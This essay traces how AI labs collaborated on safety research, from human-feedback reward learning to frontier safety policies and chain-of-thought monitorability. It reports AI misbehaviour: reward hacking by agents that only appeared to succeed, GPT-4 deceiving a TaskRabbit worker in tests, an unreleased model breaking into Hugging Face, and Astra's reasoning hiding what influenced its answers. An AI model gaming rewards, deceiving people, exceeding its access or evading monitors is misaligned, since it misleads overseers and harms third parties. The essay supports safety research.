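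The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes a formula for the reward. That works for a video game with a score but is difficult for a task such as doing a graceful backflip. Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with people's judgements:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
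2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment in a clip a score and adds up the scores.
4. The agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model.
5. The person compares clips of the agent's new behaviour, the reward model learns from the answers, and the cycle continues.

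If the reward model gives clip A a total score of a and clip B a total of b, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, for example, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 71%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the two scores to make B more likely next time. Chess ratings are similar, since the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

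To save people's time, the team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which questions would be useful, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing clips at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one that trained on the real reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one that trained on the game's score. In Qbert it never got past the first level. People needed less than an hour and about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that staff had spent two hours writing a reward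 formula for the same trick, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant.

The method was also cheap. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human labor, which would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

Some of the failures resembled the reward hacking described in the 2016 paper. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Another agent was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

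### Who did what

*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), named three people from each lab: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind, and Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI. The preprint listed no employer for Brown, but the announcement shows that he did the work at OpenAI. The conference version lists him under Google Brain, with a footnote saying he did the work at OpenAI. Anyone who overlooked the footnote would count four authors from Google, including DeepMind's three, and two from OpenAI.

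Neither lab specified in its announcement which side did what, and in the acknowledgements the team only thanked both labs for supporting the collaboration. The software doesn't show who did what either, because all of it was public. The team used OpenAI's collection of test environments, Google's machine learning software and, for the Atari games, a training algorithm from DeepMind.

Other evidence suggests that the labs did work together. Six people, three from each lab, produced a single algorithm and a single set of experiments, so it is unlikely that either lab merely lent its name. Leike also knew the experiment in detail, which suggests that he had worked on it. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained why the reward model broke down when people stopped giving feedback, and mentioned a remedy that the team had not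 yet tried.

Even so, the labs took little risk in sharing the method. Neither had to give the other access to an unreleased product, and OpenAI was still a non-profit. The collaboration shows that researchers at the two labs could work closely on a method with no obvious commercial value at the time. It is weaker evidence that they would have done the same with a method that was already commercially valuable.

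### From backflips to chatbots

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that follow-up work was under way and that he hoped OpenAI and DeepMind would work together more closely. Later in 2018, Leike, Legg and Amodei wrote *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* with three others, which added examples of people playing the games to the comparisons between clips. None of the three had changed employer since the first paper, so this was a second collaboration between the labs.

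OpenAI then applied the method to language models without DeepMind. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), people compared two summaries of a text instead of two clips. The paper's nine authors included Amodei and Christiano but nobody from DeepMind. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. In 2022 OpenAI used human comparisons to train models to follow instructions, and later that year it trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

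Leike was an author of the 2022 paper on following instructions, but as an OpenAI employee. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, reports that Leike had worked at DeepMind for four years, partly on learning from human feedback, before joining OpenAI in early 2021. So Leike brought anything he had learned at DeepMind after the joint papers to OpenAI by changing jobs. Dario Amodei had meanwhile left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which used human feedback to train its own models. His website describes him as a co-inventor of the technique.

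In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, one founder recalls that learning from human feedback was "the whole reason" for making OpenAI's language models larger, because the smaller ones were not capable enough for the technique to work. The founder was speaking years later, and other people at OpenAI may have had other reasons. But if the recollection is even partly right, a method that two labs developed as safety research affected how large OpenAI made its models, as well as how safely they behaved.

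It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI owed to DeepMind. The 2017 paper described the method in enough detail for others to use, and in 2023 Meta used human comparisons to train the chat version of Llama 2, though nobody from Meta had co-written the paper. Working on it probably gave both labs a head start, but the author lists can't show how large that was or whether either lab would have developed the technique alone.

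### Two later position papers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had 59 authors from 30 organisations. Ten worked at OpenAI and five at Google, but none listed DeepMind as an affiliation. The paper grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Many companies had published ethical principles, but these were not binding and were hard for outsiders to check, so the participants looked for ways to make developers' promises verifiable. One of the paper's questions is how a developer can verify that its competitors will follow good practice and not cut corners to gain an advantage.

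The paper's ten recommendations include research into outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws or biases, and more sharing of information about incidents. A lab that acted on these would send a much stronger signal than one whose staff only signed the paper, because signing commits nobody to anything. According to a footnote, a listed author may have written, researched or reviewed as little as one section, and only the five lead authors necessarily endorse the whole paper. Two of the five were at OpenAI and none was at Google. A Google employee could therefore be listed after reviewing a few pages, even if they disagreed with other parts.

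*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) again had a short author list. Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google and Schulman was at OpenAI. The paper proposed four areas of research: making systems withstand rare events and attacks, monitoring them for misuse and hidden behaviour, aligning them with human values that are hard to specify, and reducing wider dangers such as cyberattacks. It gave deliberate attacks far more attention than the 2016 paper had. One example is a facial recognition system with a secret "backdoor" that lets an intruder wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building.

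The 2021 paper also warns that competition may push companies to take shortcuts, but it has just one author from Google and one from OpenAI. Schulman and Steinhardt had both worked on the 2016 paper, and the acknowledgements mention a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. The paper is therefore better evidence that a group of researchers had stayed in touch for five years than that the two companies had begun to cooperate.

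### What the shared agenda left out

If researchers at several labs adopt the same list of problems, they may also overlook the same things. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real failures and found that the technical descriptions missed much of what had gone wrong.

For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe examined a system that IBM built to recommend cancer treatments. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and published studies. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change the system's predictions. In the terms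 of the 2016 paper, the system was learning from an easily obtained substitute for the real goal. Raji and Dobbe argue that one should also ask whether machine learning suited the task at all, and note that IBM had more success with genetic data, which is more consistent.

Raji and Dobbe's example for safe exploration is a fatal crash during an Uber road test in 2018. Managers could have checked after a drive whether the test driver had been paying attention, but they rarely did. Investigators blamed the company's poor safety culture, which a better learning algorithm would not have fixed. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should cover engineering practice and the people a system affects, and that a small group of developers should not decide what counts as safe.

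Part of this criticism is about the scope of the 2016 paper, which explicitly set aside topics such as privacy, fairness and policy. Three hand-picked problems also can't show how often organisational failures matter more than technical ones. But the Uber crash was an accident even in the narrow sense that Amodei and colleagues used, and their five categories still don't explain it well. Drawing authors from four institutions did little to prevent this kind of gap, because they had similar training and, as Amodei said, the same general perspective.

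### Joint work or a shared view?

The 2017 paper does far better on the checklist for joint papers than the other three. It is the only one that reports new experiments, and the two labs followed it with a second joint study. OpenAI later used the method in its products. However, neither lab gave the other access to an unreleased model, and the record doesn't show who wrote the code. The paper is good evidence that the labs worked together and that a team of six shared know-how, but not that commercial secrets passed between the companies.

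The 2016 paper mainly records a shared view. Writing it together may have taught its authors something, but it required no exchange of data or unpublished methods. The paper had some early practical influence. According to OpenAI's announcement, some of the problems were already part of OpenAI Gym, the company's public collection of test environments. Outside researchers could use those environments too, so this is better evidence of the agenda's appeal than of any private exchange with Google.

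The 2021 paper is similar, with an even weaker link between the companies. The 2020 paper is the weakest evidence of a shared view, despite having the most authors, because most of them did not have to agree with all of it. It may still have given people from many organisations a reason to talk, particularly at the workshop, but the author list doesn't show whether anyone from Google talked to anyone from OpenAI.

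## The 2023 paper on extreme risks and what labs did next

When "Model evaluation for extreme risks" came out in May 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were competing to sell chatbots and access to their models. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, and the rest came from universities and non-profits. Within a year of this position paper, each of the three labs had published a policy much like the one it recommended. This makes it a promising example of a joint paper that changed what rival companies do, although the timing is also consistent with several other explanations.

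### Testing for danger and acting on the results

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable political upheaval. Developers already tested their models for bias and false statements, but had hardly any tests for danger on this scale. Shevlane and colleagues recommend dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a computer system, and alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do, such as resisting shutdown.

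The paper's rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. A model that could explain how to make a biological weapon but refuses to do so still counts as highly dangerous, and the developer needs very strong evidence that the refusals will hold before releasing it.

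The results should then affect four kinds of decision:

- **Training.** The developer tests smaller models before a large training run and keeps testing during the run. If the results are worrying, it delays or pauses the run, changes its methods, or trains a weaker model.
- **Deployment.** The developer assesses the risks before release, widens access gradually and continues testing afterwards. It may need to do the same before its own engineers use the model.
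- **Reporting.** The developer tells regulators, outside researchers and sometimes other labs what it found.
- **Security.** The developer protects the model from thieves and disloyal staff, and also guards against the model itself.

Labs were already doing some of this. ARC Evals, the testing team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wide release to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves. In these tests GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) on 17 March, two months before the joint paper. OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model tries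 to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word.

The paper combined these separate efforts into one scheme and recommended that every frontier developer write an internal policy for running such tests and responding to the results.

### The February workshop

The acknowledgements are better evidence of exchange between labs than the author list. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Leung organised the workshop. The title page lists Leung at OpenAI, but the acknowledgements give no employer for Adler or le Roux. Together these show that someone from OpenAI helped organise the workshop, but not whether anyone from another lab did.

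A team led from Google DeepMind thanked people for discussions at a workshop that an OpenAI employee had helped organize. Staff from the two labs probably spent at least part of a day discussing how to test models. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until mid-March, so anyone who described tests of it at the February workshop would have been sharing unpublished information with competitors. However, the paper does not name the participants or describe what they discussed.

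The paper's acknowledgements also name people who commented on it but are not listed as authors, including Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI.

The authors' jobs affect what each lab could have learned. Leung and Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, so they were well placed to influence company policy but less likely than an engineer to pick up the practical details of running a test. If the project passed anything from one lab to another, it was more likely to be ideas about rules than technical know-how.

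### What the paper advised labs not to share

Shevlane and colleagues wanted to limit what labs tell each other. If a lab shared test results before releasing a model, a competitor could learn that a better product was coming and rush out its own. Dangerous abilities also tend to increase with general ability, so a lab could see from a rival's results that it was falling behind and neglect safety to catch up.

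They suggested a more limited rule as one possibility. Labs would promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems, describing the model's training only in outline unless a particular type of method was causing the problem. Labs would also report when a model had passed certain danger thresholds, and would wait until release to share more. They could set the thresholds high to avoid giving away details. If the threshold on a hacking test were 80, a lab whose model improved from 60 to 70 would report nothing, and a lab whose model reached 85 would report only that it had passed 80.

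The paper also advises caution about sharing test datasets and elicitation techniques (ways of drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use), because someone with bad intentions could use either to make a model more dangerous. But a rival's testing team would most like to know the elicitation techniques, since a weak one can make a dangerous model look safe. If the authors followed their own advice, they left their most useful knowledge out of the paper and may not have shared it with each other either.

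### Three policies within a year

Anthropic was the first of the three labs to publish a policy. The version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins on 19 September 2023, less than four months after the paper. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, in which it committed to tracking catastrophic risks through evaluations and recording the level of each risk before and after it added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) followed with its Frontier Safety Framework.

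| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations |
| March 2023 | ARC Evals publishes an update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| May 2023 | "Model evaluation for extreme risks" |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first policy |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first policy |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
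| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind's version 3.1 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.4 |

The latest versions are 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but was still applying the existing one in September.

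The order of publication counts slightly against the idea that the paper caused the policies. Google DeepMind led the paper and supplied nearly half its authors, but was the last of the three labs to publish a policy. Anthropic, which had only one author on the paper, was the first. A large company may take longer to approve such a document, and Anthropic may have started writing its policy before the paper appeared.

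### The nine dangerous capabilities

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, and the table below shows which of them the labs now track. "Yes" means a lab has a danger threshold for the capability, and "in part" means a broader threshold partly covers it. "Under study" means OpenAI has put the capability, or something close to it, in a separate group of research categories. The sources are Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

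| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | no | yes | yes |
| Deception | in part | under study | in part |
| Persuasion and manipulation | no | no | yes |
| Political strategy | no | no | no |
| Weapons acquisition | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-horizon planning | in part | under study | no |
| AI development | yes | yes | yes |
| Situational awareness | no | no | yes |
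| Self-proliferation | no | under study | no |

Situational awareness is a model's ability to identify what it is and detect whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is its ability to escape its environment, obtain computing power and run copies of itself.

All three labs have thresholds for two of the nine capabilities, weapons acquisition and AI development. Google DeepMind has thresholds for five capabilities, OpenAI for three and Anthropic for two. If each had picked that many at random from the list, they would have about 0.4 in common on average, so the labs agree more than chance would suggest. But they could have thought of biological weapons without a joint paper, and companies that already use AI to write software would naturally wonder what happens when it can improve itself.

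If a lab adopted an unusual item from the paper, that would be better evidence of influence than if it adopted an obvious one. The paper's more distinctive items are political strategy, situational awareness and self-proliferation. None of the labs has a threshold for political strategy. Only Google DeepMind has one for situational awareness, which it combines with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind led the paper and could have learned the idea from its own staff, so even if the paper influenced this choice, that would not show knowledge spreading between companies.

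The first policies from all three labs covered autonomy in some form, including self-proliferation, a model's ability to copy itself or keep itself running. Their current policies have no separate threshold for that ability. The labs therefore agreed most closely on self-proliferation at the start, when the paper, or the tests ARC Evals had carried out, should have had the most influence.

Google DeepMind's policy took longer to include the paper's other half, alignment evaluation. The 2024 version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Its own researchers had warned about this risk in the joint paper more than 20 months earlier.

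### Comparing the co-authors' labs with other companies

The three labs' policies might resemble each other because all AI companies' policies are much the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which features appear in the policies of twelve companies. Nine of those companies had no author on the 2023 paper, so their policies can be compared with those of the three labs.

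| Feature of the policy | Three labs with authors on the paper | Nine other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 3 | 4 |
| How often to test | 3 | 6 |
| Who is accountable | 3 | 9 |
| How to update the policy | 3 | 9 |

The policies of the co-authors' three labs have every feature, while the other companies' policies have gaps. This would be expected if the paper had influenced them, but the difference is small. Eight of the twelve policies have conditions for halting development, so three companies chosen at random would have about a 25% chance of all having them. For drawing out a model's abilities, the chance is about 16%. The three labs also train some of the most capable models and receive far more public attention than companies such as Naver or Cohere, so they might have written fuller policies without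 the paper.

A policy can also include a feature but develop it weakly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. All twelve policies address accountability in some way, but the median score for risk governance was only 20%.

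On governance, Anthropic, which had one author on the 2023 paper, scored 49%, OpenAI scored 35%, and Google DeepMind, which had ten authors, scored 12%. Scores across all twelve companies ranged from 7% to 49%, so these three labs differed almost as much as the whole group. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had published, so Google DeepMind may have stronger procedures than it describes. Many of the criteria also concern matters the 2023 paper barely discusses, such as risk committees.

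External auditing is a fairer test, because Shevlane and colleagues wanted independent auditors to examine models and developers' risk assessments. Anthropic scored 75% for external audits, OpenAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with no author on the paper, scored highest, at 90%.

The scores for sharing information with other companies and governments are just as uneven. Anthropic received 90% for firm commitments that included reporting worrying weapons-related capabilities to the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind received 50% and OpenAI 10%. People from all three labs had co-authored a paper that suggested a reporting rule between developers, but the labs did not adopt a common one in their policies. The labs may share more privately.

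### How the commitments changed

The paper's rule of thumb is to judge a model by what it can do, regardless of what competitors have released. The labs have since moved towards comparing their models' risks with those of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's version 2.0 did not take competitors' models into account, while version 3.0 allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that it would add little to the risk that other models already posed. Meta's threshold applied only if its model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If every company reasons this way, one lab's lower standards can lead the others to lower theirs.

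Google DeepMind also made several commitments less precise in September 2025. Its earlier threshold for AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". The company also changed a statement that it would update its safety arguments after further testing to say that it might. Some later changes were stricter. In April 2026, it added lower thresholds to catch some risks earlier and recommended stronger protection against theft for models that people could misuse.

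Anthropic made the most discussed change. Its old policy specified safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't meet them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with plans it expects to carry out whatever other labs do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

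The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, while acknowledging that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting something similar. This matters because competitors might have relaxed or tightened their own plans depending on how firm they thought Anthropic's promise was.

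The new policy is stronger in other ways. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

OpenAI narrowed its list in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion and moved several other capabilities into the research categories. In August 2026, it took a step very close to what the joint paper had recommended. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability, and it confirmed this in *Path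 to Astra* on 1 September.

OpenAI was applying its own framework and responding to an accident, so it is hard to credit the 2023 paper with this pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly managed test could itself cause harm, but OpenAI apparently extended its monitoring only after the accident.

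### Other explanations for the similarities

ARC Evals could have influenced all three labs independently of the joint paper. It had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic before the paper came out, and all three labs' first policies covered its speciality, the ability of models to copy themselves. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center was also an author of the paper. The two labs whose models ARC Evals had tested were the first to publish policies, which is consistent with this influence but would happen a third of the time if the order were random.

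If ARC Evals was the common source, knowledge may have passed between rivals through an outside tester. A tester that has seen two labs' unreleased models can give each better advice, even if it keeps every detail confidential. The co-authorship tie between OpenAI and Anthropic would then be a by-product of each lab's relationship with ARC Evals.

Government action explains the later policies better than the earliest one. Anthropic published before the British government issued guidance on such policies in October 2023, and all three labs published before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published only four days before the summit opened, though, and may have had it in mind. The companies that made commitments in Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their policies. That deadline probably explains why xAI published one that month and Google DeepMind updated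 its own.

Laws have since added to the pressure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it, and the European Union's code of practice also calls for one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets these rules. Such laws make companies more likely to have policies on the same subjects. They may also encourage companies to write vaguer policies that promise less, since companies can be fined for breaking their own promises.

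There is direct evidence that the labs read each other's policies. In a footnote, Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's work, the British guidance and reports from the Frontier Model Forum as part of the discussion that informed its own policy. It doesn't say which ideas came from which source, but the wording of the thresholds offers some clues.

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies on AI that can do AI research are closer to each other than either is to the 2023 paper their staff wrote together. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's equivalent is a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Both policies recommend about the same level of security for such a model, level 4 on a scale devised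 by RAND, an American research organisation. The 2023 paper describes the danger as a model that could build new AI systems from scratch or make developers of dangerous AI much more productive, and it doesn't compare costs or recommend a RAND level.

Anthropic's policy also treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a sign of danger. Google DeepMind used the same figure as an example in early 2025 and later removed it. One lab may have copied the other, both may have heard the idea from a third party, or each may have chosen it independently because a doubling is an obvious round number.

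If the labs mostly copied published policies, they did so selectively. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A lab can easily copy the headings of a rival's policy, but copying a commitment to outside audits means paying for the audits and accepting the results. People who changed employers could also have taken ideas with them, which would be hard to distinguish from copying.

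### Telling the explanations apart

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic had a draft of its policy before February 2023, the policy can't have started with the workshop or the paper, though either could have changed it. If the first draft came soon after the workshop and used its ideas, the case for influence would be much stronger. A list of workshop participants would also help, especially if some of them later wrote their companies' policies.

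Records of advice from ARC Evals could distinguish its influence from the paper's. If ARC Evals had given OpenAI and Anthropic the same suggestion, and it later appeared in both policies but not in the joint paper, the paper would not be needed to explain the similarity. An idea that appeared in the paper and in all three policies, but not in anything from ARC Evals, would be evidence of the paper's influence.

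None of these documents is public, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The published policies do allow a more modest test. A researcher could choose distinctive clauses, such as the comparison of an AI system's cost with that of human researchers, and find the earliest version of any company's policy that contains each one. The researcher would then check what connected each later adopter to the company that used the clause first:

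1. If companies with no personal connection adopted the clause as quickly as the rest, they probably copied it from the published policy.
2. If it spread first among companies that METR had advised, METR is the more likely source.
3. If many companies adopted it just before a summit or a legal deadline, governments probably had something to do with it.
4. If it appeared first at the labs that wrote the 2023 paper, and the paper contains the idea, joint authorship becomes a serious candidate.

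Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies that show what changed between recent versions. Google DeepMind and xAI have sometimes changed their commitments without explaining why, so a researcher would have to compare their versions line by line. Even then, the labs may have discussed a clause privately long before any of them published it. People who attended the February 2023 workshop might be able to say more, if their current or former employers let them.

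## Multi-lab papers of 2025 and 2026

"Chain of Thought Monitorability", which Korbak and colleagues posted in July 2025, is a position paper by 41 authors from 17 organisations about reading the text that AI models write while they work through a problem. Its effects are easier to follow than those of the 2023 paper because outsiders can check whether developers followed at least some of its recommendations. Within three months, Google DeepMind published a way to measure how readable that text is. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model had become substantially harder to monitor in this way, but still released it.

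### Why readable reasoning helps oversight

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A person or a second AI model can read this text and flag signs that the first model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this often works. The first is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, although this may not last. The second is that they need to on hard enough tasks. Nearly all leading models pass information through a fixed series of layers in one direction each time they produce a piece of text, so they can carry an intermediate result back to the first layer only by writing it down.

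Developers could lose this advantage in several ways. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep a model's notes in plain English. Training that rewards reasoning that looks good may make the text a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Even text that looks harmless doesn't prove that a model is safe, so Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

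### Authors, senior authors and endorsers

The paper's two first authors worked outside the labs. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which also tests them. The institute and OpenAI each had six authors on the paper, Google DeepMind had eleven, Anthropic had five, and Meta and Amazon had one each.

Outsiders seem to have brought the group together, but the labs may have had more say than the order of names suggests. The title page lists three people as equal senior authors: Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Senior authors usually guide a project, so each of these labs probably had at least one person closely involved.

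Many of the joint paper's authors had already studied the subject with colleagues at their own companies. Five of the six from OpenAI had co-written a paper in March 2025 on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour. Four of the five from Anthropic had co-written a paper on how models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced their answers. Three from Google DeepMind published an experiment on monitoring in the same month as the joint paper. So the labs ran their experiments separately, and their staff then wrote the argument together. Co-authors at other labs may have heard Google DeepMind's results early, but all three labs' papers were public by the time the joint paper appeared.

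OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the authors, but they spoke only for themselves, so the paper did not commit OpenAI to anything. A chief scientist is much better placed to act on a paper about training methods than the governance staff who represented OpenAI on the 2023 paper.

The title page also names four "expert endorsers" who are not authors: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Listing them separately suggests that the authors did more than agree with the text, but doesn't show how much more. Software that extracts affiliations could mistake the endorsers for authors, which would raise the number of organisations from 17 to 20 and the number of ties between them from 136 to 190. Two of the three added organisations would be AI companies.

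### Three requests to developers

Korbak and colleagues asked developers of frontier models to do three things:

1. **Build evaluations.** Developers and other researchers should devise tests of how well people or monitoring software can oversee a model through its written reasoning, and agree on standard ones.
2. **Publish the results.** Developers should run these tests periodically and report the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models.
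3. **Use the results in decisions.** Developers should consider them, along with other tests, when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The second request is the easiest to check, since anyone can look for the results in a system card. A lab can meet the third just by considering a bad result and then releasing the model anyway. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if further training had made its reasoning harder to follow, but it might also accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a dramatic improvement in behaviour.

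The paper makes no recommendation about showing models' reasoning to users. If they saw it, users could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassing text might train its models to produce reasoning that only looks safe.

### Two labs and two measures

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) cites the joint paper's call for standard evaluations. All four authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Scott Emmons and Shah, had signed the joint paper.

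A language model gives each piece of reasoning two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. Emmons and colleagues used difficult problems and scored only reasoning that led to correct answers, because if a model solves a problem that is too hard to do without written reasoning, that reasoning should contain the necessary steps.

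They checked the measure by damaging good examples of reasoning. Replacing words with nonsense or putting the text into code cut the legibility score to half of the maximum or less, and removing steps lowered the coverage score. They then tested five models, which all scored very well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and the lowest-scoring model, Qwen3 235B, scored 97.3% and 95.3%. Because the scores are so high, the measure is more useful as an early warning than for ranking models.

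One of the five models was GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so Google DeepMind could test it without OpenAI's help. But the team could include only models whose full reasoning it could read. A joint experiment could also have covered both labs' best private models if each lab had let the other read its models' reasoning.

OpenAI measures something different in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, OpenAI adds a hint to a problem and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. It then compares the monitor's judgement with what happened. In its basic form, the score, "g-mean²", is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90%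 would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score 0 because it clears nothing. OpenAI also corrects some of the scores for noise.

The two measures can score the same text differently. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Google DeepMind's measure could give such reasoning full marks, because the text is clear and leads to the answer. OpenAI's measure would score it lower, because the monitor can't identify what influenced the model. Both labs have built the evaluations their employees asked for, but they have not agreed on a common standard.

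### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI published the system card on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The card has a long section on monitorability, which reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models and cites the 2025 paper for the principle that written reasoning can reveal more than actions and final answers alone.

A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text. One that saw only actions and answers did better, but one that saw everything still did worse at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Astra could also do far more without writing. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

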